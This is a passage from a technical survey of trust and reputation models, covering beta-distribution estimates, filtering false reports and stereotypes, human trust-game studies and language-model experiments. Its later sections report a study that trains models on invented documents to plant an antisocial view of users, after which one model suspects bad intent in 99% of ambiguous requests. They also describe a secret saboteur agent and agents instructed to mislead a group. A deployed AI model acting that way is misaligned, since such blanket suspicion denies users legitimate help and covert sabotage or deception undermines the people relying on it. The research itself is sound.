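The first five interactions halve the error to 0.12, but the next 15 reduce it only to 0.07. Five interactions with each of the 101 providers would also result in about 250 defections, because the average provider cooperates only half the time.

The beta formula suits this population because the providers are spread exactly as the uniform prior assumes. If every seller instead delivered 95% of its orders, the buyer's first estimate of d would be 0.45 too high. After ten orders, the average estimate would still be 0.125, two and a half times the true value.

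### Asking other agents

The simplest way for a buyer to get more evidence is to ask other buyers for their records and add them to its own. Suppose a buyer has placed one order with a seller and received it, and three other buyers report records of (8, 1), (4, 0) and (6, 1). Adding these to the buyer's own record of (1, 0) gives (19, 2), which lowers d from 0.33 to 0.13.

According to Teacy and colleagues, the total is as good as if the buyer had placed all 21 orders itself, provided the other buyers report truthfully and the seller treats every buyer alike.

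Teacy and colleagues simulated a trustor that could consult 20 sources. They compared how well it did using only its own record, only the sources' reports, or both. When the trustor had few interactions of its own, using both worked about as well as using reports alone. In some cases it did slightly worse, which they attribute to the greater weight TRAVOS gives to direct evidence.

Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether extra sources of information help agents choose better partners. His model, FIRE, can combine an agent's own ratings with two kinds of report. Witness reports come from other agents that the agent finds and asks. References are ratings that a provider collects from its past clients and shows to the agent. By default, witness reports get half the weight of direct experience and references get a quarter, because Huynh expected references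 to exaggerate the provider's quality.

His simulated market had 100 providers, 45 of them bad, and each interaction was worth between −10 and 10 to the client. Agents that chose providers at random lost about 1 per interaction. Agents that used either witness reports or references as well as direct experience did better than those that used direct experience alone, and they improved sooner.

References were especially useful at the start. Agents that used only direct experience and witness reports lost 0.50 on their first interaction and gained 2.57 on their tenth. Agents that also used references gained 0.71 on their first and 5.89 on their tenth. But everyone in this test was honest, and the population did not change.

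Huynh also tested changing populations, comparing the full FIRE model with SPORAS, which collects everyone's ratings in one place. When up to 2% of providers were replaced after each round, FIRE's users still gained about 6 per interaction. When providers could suddenly switch to a different level of quality, FIRE's users gained about 4, while SPORAS's users did about as badly as agents that chose at random. SPORAS had an advantage for new clients, who could use its existing ratings from their first interaction. Turnover should make reports more valuable, since agents must keep starting new records. However, these tests do not separate the effect of reports from the effects of FIRE's other features, such as its rapid forgetting of old ratings.

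Barber and Kim, in *Soft Security*, compared agents that learned about others from their own experience with agents that learned from recommendations. They measured how long an agent's belief took to get halfway to the truth, how far it overshot, and how large the remaining error was. They found a trade-off between responding quickly to changes and resisting noise. In Yu and colleagues' summary, direct evidence is the most useful in the long run, but reports give an accurate picture sooner. Yu and colleagues add that the experiments did not consider biased reports. Barber and Kim suggest using both kinds of evidence if the agent can handle the extra computation and communication.

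### Reports that are biased or false

On eBay, buyers left feedback on more than half their purchases, and it was almost always positive. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. If buyers keep quiet about bad sellers because they fear retaliation, the reported number of defections will be too low.

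The feedback still helped to predict how sellers would behave, but eBay's summary score used it poorly. The score was the number of users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback. A seller with 300 positive and 60 negative ratings would score higher than one with 200 positive ratings and no negative ones.

Deliberate lies can do more damage. In the TRAVOS simulation, a lying source reversed the truth, so if it estimated that a provider cooperated 90% of the time, it reported 10%. Suppose 20 buyers each have a record of (9, 1) with a seller, but half of them report (1, 9). The reports add up to (100, 100), which gives a d of 0.5. A buyer that believed them all would be wrong about the seller and as confident as if it had placed 200 orders itself.

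TRAVOS therefore checks how reliable each source has been before using its report:

1. The trustor finds earlier occasions on which the source gave a similar opinion. In Teacy and colleagues' illustration, opinions are similar if they fall in the same fifth of the scale from 0 to 1.
2. It counts how many of its own interactions after those opinions succeeded and how many failed, and draws a beta distribution from the counts.
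3. It calculates ρ, the share of the area under this curve that lies in the same fifth of the scale. This is its estimate of the probability that the source is accurate.
4. It moves the new report towards a uniform prior. If E is the average of the reported curve, the adjusted average is 0.5 + ρ × (E − 0.5). TRAVOS adjusts the curve's standard deviation in the same way, then converts the result back into counts.

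The next table applies these steps to a report of (18, 2).

| Trustor's experience after similar reports from this source | ρ | What the report counts as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | (0.8, 0.3) |
| 9 of 10 orders arrived | 0.68 | (5.3, 1.1) |
| 1 of 10 orders arrived | 0.00 | (0, 0) |

A stranger's report about 20 orders counts as roughly one order, and even a report from a source with a good history counts as only about six. This protects the trustor from sources that exaggerate their experience, but it also requires the trustor to have a history with each source, which a buyer new to the market doesn't have.

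In the TRAVOS experiment, the trustor judged each source from ten earlier interactions. When half of the sources lied, combining the sources' reports with direct evidence temporarily gave a larger error than using direct evidence alone. The trustor's own record was probably by then good enough that the lies made its estimate worse, but still too short to outweigh them. With 20 earlier interactions per source, the effect disappeared. When every source lied, a trustor that relied only on reports did worse than one that always guessed 0.5.

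Other filters need less history. A trustor can discard reports that differ greatly from the majority, but this fails if most sources lie. It can also discard reports that contradict its own experience of the seller, but Yu and colleagues point out that reports are meant to help trustors that lack such experience.

*Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) describes another method, BLADE, which learns how each source's reports relate to actual behaviour. A source that always reverses the truth is then as informative as an honest one. But BLADE also needs enough experience with each source.

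### Sellers that treat buyers differently

Truthful reports can also be misleading, and checking whether the reporters are honest won't reveal the problem. Teacy and colleagues note that a trustee may put more effort into serving agents it values. If a seller delivers 98% of orders from large customers and 80% of orders from small ones, a small buyer that relies on large customers' reports will estimate d at about 0.02 instead of 0.20.

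In FIRE's simulated market, two clients could also honestly give the same provider different ratings, because the quality of service fell with distance once a client was outside the provider's normal range. SPORAS treated all ratings equally and, after 20 rounds, used an average of about 28 in each evaluation, compared with four for FIRE. But in the unchanging market, FIRE's users gained about 40% more over random choice than SPORAS's users did. Huynh attributes this to the greater weight that FIRE gives to an agent's own experience.

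### Using stereotypes

If nobody has dealt with a seller, there are no reports to collect. The buyer can then replace the uniform prior with one based on its experience of similar sellers. In this field, a stereotype is an expectation about an unknown partner that the trustor has learned from others with the same visible features.

Liu and colleagues' model, StereoTrust, sorts partners into groups by features such as location or the type of goods they sell. The trustor adds up its outcomes with all members of a group and applies the beta formula to the total. If a stranger belongs to several groups, the trustor averages the results, giving more weight to groups it has had more transactions with.

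Suppose a new seller from Rotterdam sells electronics. The buyer's record is (30, 10) with electronics sellers and (9, 1) with sellers from Rotterdam. These records give d values of 0.26 and 0.17, weighted 0.8 and 0.2. The buyer therefore starts with an estimate of 0.24 for the new seller instead of 0.5.

StereoTrust chooses features by information gain, which measures how well a feature separates honest partners from dishonest ones. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

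entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of honest partners. Entropy is 0 if they are all honest or all dishonest, and 1 if the group is evenly split. Suppose a buyer knows 20 sellers, of which ten are honest. Ten sellers publish a street address, and eight of those are honest. Only two of the other ten are honest. Dividing the sellers by this feature reduces the average entropy from 1 to 0.72, so the information gain is 0.28. A feature that is equally common among honest and dishonest sellers has a gain of zero.

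Liu and colleagues tested the model on data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and rated each other's reviews. They treated each rating as a transaction, which succeeded if the reader rated the review "very helpful" or better. The groups were product categories in which a user had written or rated reviews. They also simulated a more hostile version in which 40% of the agents were dishonest. The table shows the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

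| Evidence used | Epinions | Hostile simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes alone | 0.101 | 0.179 |
| Other agents' reports alone | 0.129 | 0.154 |
| Stereotypes and reports | 0.051 | 0.101 |

In the Epinions test that relied on reports alone, the trustor used only reports from agents it had classified as honest, but in the simulation it could not exclude reports from dishonest agents.

The combined method divides each group into honest and dishonest halves, based on the trustor's own experience. It then asks other agents what share of their transactions with the stranger succeeded. Suppose the success rate is 0.95 in the honest half and 0.30 in the dishonest half, and other agents report a rate of 0.85 for the stranger. The reported rate is much closer to that of the honest half, so the method gives that half 85% of the weight. The method uses reports only to place the stranger within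 the group, but it still needs agents that have dealt with the stranger.

Stereotypes alone were poor at identifying bad reviewers on Epinions. More than 91% of ratings were favourable, so most trustors had too few bad experiences to form negative stereotypes, and they overestimated the worst reviewers. The low average error is therefore weak evidence that stereotypes protect against cheating. A trustor that gave every reviewer the same high score might also have had a low average error, but the test did not include this comparison. In the simulation, stereotypes had an average error of 0.13 for honest agents and 0.26 for dishonest ones.

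An agent with too little experience to form its own stereotypes can borrow them from other agents. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten trustors with fewer than five interactions each. The trustors' average error was 0.124 when they chose providers of stereotypes by past accuracy and 0.143 when they chose at random. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) also let agents share stereotypes, and show that stereotyping can help agents detect unwanted bias in the reports they receive.

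Burnett and colleagues learned stereotypes with a decision tree, which sorts partners by one feature after another. For example, it might separate sellers with new accounts from those with old ones, then divide the new accounts by whether they accept returns. Each final branch gives a predicted rate of cooperation, which can replace the 0.5 that subjective logic assumes for a stranger. Yu and colleagues note in their review that Burnett and colleagues lacked suitable data to show which features were useful.

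### When stereotypes mislead

Stereotypes help only if visible features are related to behaviour. Sreenivas and Cohen tested this in their simulated market, where each buyer chose from 25 randomly selected sellers at every step and earned between 0 and 1 from each purchase. When features predicted quality, the best buyers relied on memory for sellers they knew and used stereotypes only for the rest. They earned 432 over 500 purchases, compared with 458 for a buyer that could see every seller's true quality.

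When features had no connection with quality, the same buyers earned about 12% less. Buyers that relied only on stereotypes earned about 0.5 per purchase, which is what they would have earned by choosing at random. They used the group average even for sellers they knew, about whom they had better evidence.

Sreenivas and Cohen also tested buyers that used no stereotypes and assigned the same quality to every unknown seller. These buyers did best when they assumed a quality of 0.7, although the true average was 0.5. This is probably because optimism led them to try more sellers, and the benefit of what they learned outweighed the occasional bad purchase.

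Even an accurate stereotype can be unfair to individuals. Suppose sellers from one region defect on 30% of orders on average, but some of them never defect. A buyer who accepts at most a 10% risk would refuse them all, and so get no new evidence that could correct the stereotype. A bad start with one seller can therefore lead the buyer to refuse many others it has never dealt with. Liu and colleagues' examples of possible features include gender and country of residence, which people cannot easily change and which do not themselves make anyone cheat.

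Cheats can copy features that are easy to change. If buyers trust sellers that publish a street address, a cheat can publish a false one. Liu and colleagues argue that profiles are hard to forge when a third party maintains them, as with a seller's transaction history on eBay. They also expect the model to stop using a feature once forgery makes it uninformative, but the buyer has to lose some orders to forgers before its records show this. Features that are hard to forge can help against cheats that return under new names, since a new name does not change the seller's location or goods.

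### How quickly borrowed evidence should lose weight

Yu and colleagues report that most models combine direct evidence and reports in a weighted average:

d = γ × d(own) + (1 − γ) × d(borrowed)

γ is often fixed at 0.5, so a buyer gives half the weight to its own orders and half to other people's opinions, whether it has placed 200 orders or only one.

Another method increases γ by the linear rule that Mui and colleagues use for reliability. With a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, γ is n/185 after n orders until it reaches 1 at the 185th, where it stays. Yu and colleagues warn that placing that many orders may expose the trustor to considerable risk, and that the method assumes partners do not change.

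The rule also ignores how much borrowed evidence there is. Suppose a seller has delivered all ten of a buyer's orders, and one other buyer reports a record of (1, 1). The buyer's own d is 0.08 and the borrowed d is 0.5. With γ at 10/185, the combined estimate is 0.48, so two outcomes from someone else almost completely outweigh the buyer's own ten. Adding the counts would give (11, 1) and a d of 0.14.

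A third method is to try several values of γ and use whichever has earned the trustor the most. This lets the trustor learn from results, but Yu and colleagues point out that experts must first choose a good set of values to try.

A simpler solution is to treat borrowed evidence as a prior that is worth a fixed number of orders. If d₀ is the borrowed estimate and W is its weight in orders, the trustor's estimate is

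d = (s + W × d₀) / (r + s + W)

Like any other prior, the borrowed evidence then loses influence as real orders accumulate.

Suppose false reports put a seller's d at 0.10, but the seller defects on 40% of orders. The next table shows how the buyer's estimate changes if the buyer's own record matches the true rate.

| Buyer's own record | Own record with a uniform prior | Borrowed evidence worth 10 orders | γ rising to 1 after 185 orders |
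|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (3, 2) | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| (6, 4) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| (12, 8) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| (30, 20) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| (60, 40) | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

A buyer that stops ordering when d exceeds 0.20 would stop soon after the fifth order if it counted the borrowed evidence as ten orders. With the rising γ, it would place about 60 orders and lose about 24 of them. A buyer that used only its own record would never place the first order, which is the right decision here. But it would miss a good partner if the reports were true and the seller defected on only 10% of orders.

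The right value of W depends on how reliable the borrowed evidence is. For a stereotype, it depends on how similar the members of the group are. If their true cheating probabilities have an average of m and a standard deviation of σ, and follow a beta distribution, the stereotype is worth

W = m(1 − m) / σ² − 1

orders. With an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.09, W is about 10. If the standard deviation is 0.20, W is only about 1, because knowing the group's average says little about any one member. StereoTrust treats all outcomes within a group as if they came from one partner, so a group record of (900, 100) makes it look almost certain about a stranger even if the members differ widely.

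For reports, W can be the number of outcomes left after discounting, as in TRAVOS, but it needs an upper limit. If 20 sources each report 20 orders and the buyer counts them all in full, W is 400. With the false reports in the example, the buyer would have to place more than 200 orders of its own, and lose about 80 of them, before its estimate passed 0.20.

A buyer that uses a forgetting factor must also let the borrowed evidence fade. With a λ of 0.9, the buyer's own record never counts for more than ten orders. If W stayed at 10, reports from before its first order would still carry at least half the weight in its estimate after 1,000 orders.

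## How people and language models judge a partner from its record

Most of the trustors discussed so far are programs that use a fixed rule to turn outcomes into an estimate. People and language models also judge partners by their past behaviour, but usually without an explicit formula. Experiments show how closely their judgements follow the beta formula and what else they take into account.

### The repeated trust game

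Much of the evidence about people comes from the repeated trust game. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (Hula, Vilares and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version in which two strangers, an investor and a trustee, play ten rounds. In each round, the investor receives 20 units and sends any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. If the investor sends *a* and gets back *b*, the investor ends the round with 20 − *a* + *b* and the trustee with 3*a* − *b*.

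If the investor sends everything and the trustee returns half of what it receives, both end the round with 30. The investor breaks even if the trustee returns a third. Players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never exchange anything. The trustee would keep everything in the last round, so the investor would send nothing then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The investors in Hula and colleagues' data still sent about half their units on average.

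People respond to a partner's record in this game. King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues report in *Getting to Know You* that one player's reciprocity strongly predicted how much the other later trusted them.

Deciding what the record should contain is harder, because a trustee can return any share. In *Lifetime stressor exposure is associated with altered trust formation and social learning*, participants played with two simulated trustees. Both began by returning exactly what the participant had sent. After that, the "prosocial" trustee returned 100%, 150% or 200% of the amount sent, and the "selfish" one returned 100%, 75% or 50%. If only a loss to the investor counts as defection, a return of 100% counts as cooperation, even though the trustee has kept two thirds of the tripled money. A record that only counts cooperations and defections would also score returns of 100% and 200% the same.

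The choice of measure can also hide learning. According to the meta-analysis *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, studies typically report either people's initial trust or their average trust over the game. An investor who sends 10 units every round has the same average as one who starts at 20 and falls steadily to 0. The meta-analysis therefore measures the change from the first investment to the last, although this misses any breakdown and recovery of trust in between.

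### Learning from outcomes

Psychologists often model this kind of learning with a prediction error, the difference between what a player expected and what happened. If p is the player's estimate of the probability that the partner will cooperate, the new estimate after an outcome is

p + α × (outcome − p)

The outcome is 1 for a cooperation and 0 for a defection, and α is the learning rate. The beta formula can be written in the same way. With a uniform prior, its learning rate is

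α = 1 / (r + s + 3)

where r and s are the counts before the new outcome. The estimate moves a third of the way towards the first outcome, but only a thirteenth of the way towards the eleventh. If α stays constant instead, recent outcomes always count for more, much as they do with a forgetting factor of 1 − α.

*Effects of Direct Social Experience on Trust Decisions and Neural Reward Circuitry* tested whether people learn from prediction errors. The 18 participants first played Cyberball, a ball-tossing game, with partners, some of whom treated them better than others. They then played a trust game with the same partners. A model that learned from prediction errors fitted their choices significantly better than one that assumed every partner reciprocated half the time. It also fitted better than a model in which each participant kept a fixed belief about each partner.

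The fixed beliefs that best matched the choices were a 0.80 probability of reciprocation for the partner with a positive history and 0.61 for the one with a negative history. But adding different starting beliefs to the learning model did not improve it, so participants seem to have judged partners by their conduct in the trust game rather than in the ball game. This is evidence that people learn from outcomes, but not that their learning rate shrinks as the beta formula's does.

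Brain scans offer weak evidence that people's learning rate shrinks as they get to know a partner. The review *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Supporting Trust and Reciprocity* reports that activity in part of the prefrontal cortex is higher when people trust a new partner, and decreases once they have learned the partner's reputation. A shrinking learning rate could explain this, but so could growing familiarity with the task.

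### Descriptions of a partner's character

People often know something about a partner before the first exchange. *Who Deserves My Trust?* cites studies in which a partner's gender, nationality and facial expression affected how trustworthy others judged the partner. Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005), in *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, studied what happens when such an impression conflicts with experience. Their participants played a trust game with a "good", a "neutral" and a "bad" partner, all of whom rewarded trust equally often.

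Participants were still more willing to take risks with the good partner. Activity in the caudate nucleus, a brain area involved in learning from rewards, differed clearly between good and bad outcomes only for the neutral partner. The difference was weak for the bad partner and absent for the good one. Delgado and colleagues suggest that moral impressions can make people rely less on feedback.

Someone using Bayes' rule could behave in much the same way. Suppose a trustor starts from a uniform prior and treats each description as evidence from ten past exchanges. The good partner cooperated in nine of these and the bad partner in one. Both partners then cooperate in 10 of 20 exchanges. The estimated cheating probability, d, is 12/32, or 0.375, for the good partner and 20/32, or 0.625, for the bad one. The trustor also learns more slowly at first, because the first outcome moves the estimate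 only a thirteenth of the way towards that outcome, compared with a third without a description.

A lasting preference for the good partner therefore does not prove that people misread the outcomes. The preference would be hard to defend, however, if it did not shrink over a long record. After 100 exchanges, half of them cooperative, the two estimates should be 0.46 and 0.54.

### Players who infer each other's intentions

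A trustee's return depends partly on what it expects the investor to do next, which a simple learning model leaves out. Hula and colleagues' model lets each player reason about the other. Its main ingredients are:

- Guilt. A player with high guilt dislikes earning more than the partner. One with no guilt cooperates only when this will bring in more money later. Each player uses Bayes' rule to infer the other's guilt from past choices.
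- Depth of reasoning. At the lowest level, an investor treats the trustee's choices as random. At higher levels, it takes into account that the trustee is also learning about the investor.
- Planning. Players look between one and four rounds ahead.
- Risk aversion. Some investors value the money they keep more than the money a trustee might return.
- Irritation. A worse return than expected makes a player more likely to stop cooperating, and a better one makes this less likely. An irritated player does not plan ahead, feels no guilt and ignores what it has learned about the partner.

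Risk aversion makes it hard to infer an investor's beliefs from the amount it sends. For example, an investor that values each unit it keeps as much as 1.6 returned units would send nothing, even to a trustee that was certain to return half, because each unit sent would bring back only 1.5.

The data came from 93 pairs of players. All the investors were healthy volunteers, while 55 of the trustees had borderline personality disorder, which often makes relationships unstable. In one pair, the trustee gave a poor return in round 3, and the investor sent nothing in round 4. The same happened in rounds 6 and 7. The trustee was generous in round 8, but the investor kept sending small amounts.

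The beta formula can explain a sudden stop. If a trustee cooperates twice by returning half and then defects, d rises from 0.25 to 0.40. For each unit sent, the investor gains half a unit if the trustee cooperates and loses one if the trustee defects, so it should invest only if d is below 0.33. But the formula cannot explain why the investor started again after round 4. A round with no investment adds nothing to the record, so a strict threshold would have kept the investor out for the rest of the game.

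When Hula and colleagues simulated this investor without risk aversion or irritation, investment fell to zero after the two poor returns in only 11% and 13.5% of runs. With both included, investment fell to zero in half of the runs. In another simulation, a trustee that accounted for irritation detected the investor's retaliation and repaired the relationship with a generous return, whereas one that did not account for it failed to make the repair, and investment stayed low.

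Across all pairs, the full model predicted 44% of investors' choices and 47% of trustees', compared with 20% by chance. However, it used seven parameters for each player's ten choices. Hula and colleagues compared versions using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. Adding irritation to a model that already included risk aversion improved the investors' average score from 21.68 to 20.07. But their version of the criterion adds only about 0.46 per parameter. With the more common penalty of about 2.3, the scores would be 30.9 without irritation and 32.9 with it, so the simpler model would score better. The case for irritation therefore depends more on the breakdowns it reproduces than on its overall fit.

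### Language models shown a partner's record

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested how a language model's general view of people affects how it uses a partner's record. They trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. The documents for what they call the prosocial model described users as mostly wanting to help others, while those for the antisocial model described users as mostly wanting to exploit them. They trained each model three times.

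Each model then had $10 and could send any whole number of dollars to a partner. The amount tripled, and the partner could return some of it. Before deciding, the model sometimes saw indirect evidence about the partner, in the form of a record of three or ten exchanges with earlier participants. In a generous record the partner had returned substantial amounts, and in an exploitative one very little. In some versions, a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The table shows the average amount sent.

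| Partner | Record | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 generous exchanges | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user | 10 generous exchanges | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device | 10 generous exchanges | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person | 3 exploitative exchanges | $0 | $0 |
| Person | 10 exploitative exchanges | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device | 10 exploitative exchanges | $5.40 | $7.20 |

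A longer exploitative record made almost no difference to the antisocial model but raised the prosocial model's transfer by $4.30. If each exploitative exchange counts as a defection, the beta formula gives a d of 0.80 after three exchanges and 0.92 after ten, so the longer record is even less reason to send money and should have left the transfer at zero.

The antisocial model transferred $7.30 to a partner described as a person, but $3.70 to one with the same record described as an AI-assistant user. The prosocial model transferred nearly the same amount to both. The antisocial model also transferred about $7 more to an exploitative device than to an equally exploitative person.

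These transfers don't reliably show how much the models expected to get back. When Kumar and colleagues asked how much an AI-assistant user with a generous record would return if sent the full $10, both models answered about $15. With that expectation, a model maximizing its own money would send all $10, but the antisocial model sent $3.70. When an AI-assistant user could not return any money, the prosocial model still gave more on average than the antisocial model, so its transfers partly reflect generosity.

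In a separate test, the models saw five earlier requests from a user before judging a new request that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. Most models were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to suspect bad intent after an exploitative history than after a prosocial one. The type of history made no difference to the antisocial model, which suspected bad intent in 99% of such requests even without a history. Its general suspicion of users had become so strong that five earlier requests from one user could not change its judgement.

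Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, and found some of the same patterns. The antisocial version sent less to an unfamiliar person than the prosocial one did ($1.10 against $3.40), and more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person ($3.50 against $1.50). But the prosocial version sent more to the exploitative device than the antisocial one did, the reverse of the result for Qwen. The experiments show that training can change how a model uses a record, but the models were deliberately given extreme views, so the size of the effect in ordinary models may be quite different.

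### Language models playing repeatedly

In *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), language models build up their own records by playing a "Trust Game", a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which both players choose at the same time. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other loses 1. After each round, the match continues with a fixed probability δ, so neither player knows which round will be the last.

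In this game, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in the current round whatever the partner does, so d alone never gives a player a reason to cooperate. Cooperation is worthwhile only if it makes the partner more likely to cooperate later. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − δ) on average, while defecting at once earns 3 and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore better if δ is above 1/3, and the lowest δ Yue and colleagues tried was 0.70.

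Six models played one another, and the researchers compared them with two simple strategies, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Qwen3-max earned the highest average payoff per round, 1.867, followed by GPT-5-mini with 1.836. Grim trigger earned 1.811 and tit-for-tat 1.782. The other four models did no better than grim trigger, and DeepSeek-v3.2 came last with 1.648. All six models date from 2025, and newer models may play better.

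Yue and colleagues also published ten sample matches between Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. Both players cooperated throughout five of them. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in the first round and Gemini in the second, and cooperation never recovered. DeepSeek went back to cooperating at least once in three of these matches, but Gemini kept defecting. The beta formula would reflect such a return to cooperation, since it gives a d of 0.67 after one defection and 0.50 after a defection and a cooperation. In one eight-round match where cooperation broke down, each player earned 2 points in total, compared with 16 each in an eight-round match where both cooperated throughout.

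### Language models as labellers

A designer can also have a language model classify each event as a cooperation or a defection, which often requires understanding language. Ordinary code then counts the events and applies the beta formula, so the size of each update does not depend on the model's arithmetic or on how consistently it weighs events.

The negotiation experiment by Sarker and colleagues compared this design with two in which the model updated the trust scores itself. The five agents, one of them the secret saboteur, had up to 15 rounds to settle five issues, and a deal needed four votes. Only the trust scores carried over from one game to the next. The three methods were:

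- Beta formula: the model counted positive and negative observations, and code computed the score with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
- Rubric: the model rated each agent on five set measures, such as how often it had cast a deciding vote against a deal.
- Free-form: the model chose its own criteria.

In the rubric and free-form methods, the model calculated the new score as 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times its latest rating. This is the prediction-error rule with a constant learning rate of 0.3.

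The main analysis covered Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast. With the free-form method, Gemini's agents ranked the saboteur last in 98% of assessments, and Grok's did so in 75% to 89%. With the rubric, the figures were 74% to 77% for Gemini and 96% to 97% for Grok. The beta formula ranked the saboteur last in 90% to 95% of assessments with both models. It was not the best method for either model, but it was the safest choice for a designer who did not know which method suited the model.

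The code does not correct the model's choice of what counts as evidence. When models chose their own criteria, they gave about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction. An agent that politely blocks deals could therefore receive few negative marks under the free-form method, as the saboteur did under the beta formula.

### From knowing whom to trust to reaching a deal

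Identifying the saboteur did not by itself produce more agreements. Sarker and colleagues gave some agents only the scores, and gave others instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. They also tested uninformative scores. The table shows how often Grok's agents reached a deal when one agent was a hard bargainer, honest but holding out for better terms.

| Trust scores | Instructions on using them | Agreement rate |
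|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45.5% |
| Beta formula | No | 35.5% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | Yes | 49.0% |
| Random | Yes | 55.5% |
| Beta formula, from the games without instructions | Yes | 66.0% |
| Beta formula | Yes | 68.5% |

The agents in the fifth row received the same scores as those in the second row, and the instructions alone raised the agreement rate by 30.5 percentage points. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for agreements like these, which agents miss because they do not make good use of the trust they already have.

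Most failures were close. An honest agent proposed a deal that was acceptable to every honest party, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. This bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in less than 1% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive. A trust score shows an agent who is likely to vote no, but the agent still has to work out whether its own vote will decide the outcome.

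The benefit varied. In a harder setting with two hard bargainers, the same change raised Grok's agreement rate by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could have been chance. Instructions made no clear difference to Gemini, although its free-form scores identified the saboteur more accurately. Reasoning versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini had little to gain because they reached agreement in about 95% of games without any trust scores, so Sarker and colleagues left them out of the main analysis.

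### A reputation system for agents that share answers

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAPS, a system that directs messages between language-model agents and uses a similar division of labour. Each agent has a "watchdog", a language model that judges whether a message from another agent is useful or contains a fault such as a factual error. Code then uses the verdict to update a beta distribution, with a forgetting factor that gives older verdicts less weight. The system sends fewer messages to agents with poor reputations.

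An agent can also ask others for their records of the partner. It checks how far each report is from its own estimate, relative to the uncertainty of both. If the agent has seen nine cooperations and one defection, a report of one cooperation and nine defections differs from its estimate by 4.6 standard deviations, while a report of a single defection differs by only 1.9. The test is more tolerant of short records, which are more likely to disagree by chance. The agent gives the reports it accepts less weight than its own experience.

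The main test of the reputation system used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Li and colleagues instructed some agents to give misleading reasoning and measured how often the group's final answer was correct.

| Misleading agents | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 1 of 5 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
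| 3 of 5 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 of 10 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

Reputation made little difference in an honest group but kept performance from collapsing when most agents were misleading. With three misleading agents out of five, the system in effect learned to ignore them, and the group did about as well as one honest model answering alone, which scored between 82% and 84%.

The test does not show how much of this was due to the beta formula, because Li and colleagues switched the whole reputation system on or off, including the watchdog and the reports from other agents. A watchdog that discarded each faulty message without keeping a record might have achieved much of the gain. The misleading agents also had instructions to mislead from the start, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that gives good answers until an important question arrives.

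### Errors and extra information

A departure from the beta formula is useful if it helps the trustor predict its partner or earn more from the relationship. Using a description of a partner is therefore reasonable if such descriptions have been accurate before, and the formula can include them in its prior. It is a mistake to give a description so much weight that no realistic record could outweigh it, as the antisocial model did with its view of AI users.

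Reacting strongly to a single defection can also make sense. The formula treats d as a fixed property of the partner, but a human trustee may behave better once the investor has shown that poor returns have a cost. The investor who sent nothing and then tried again was relying on this. Gemini's refusal to cooperate again after DeepSeek had resumed cooperating is harder to justify, because it gave up future gains despite evidence that DeepSeek might be willing to cooperate.

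Many people dislike betrayal itself, so they may reasonably choose differently when a person rather than a device is responsible for the same outcomes. This could explain why someone would prefer a fair device to a fair person. It doesn't justify sending $7.20 to a device that returns very little, which makes sense only if the sender wants the other participant to have the money.

The prosocial model transferred more after a longer exploitative record. As a judgement of trustworthiness, this cannot be defended in the same way, because ten bad exchanges are stronger evidence against a partner than three. The failed negotiations involved a different kind of error. The agents' estimates were good enough to identify the saboteur, but the agents lacked a way to turn those estimates into the right vote.
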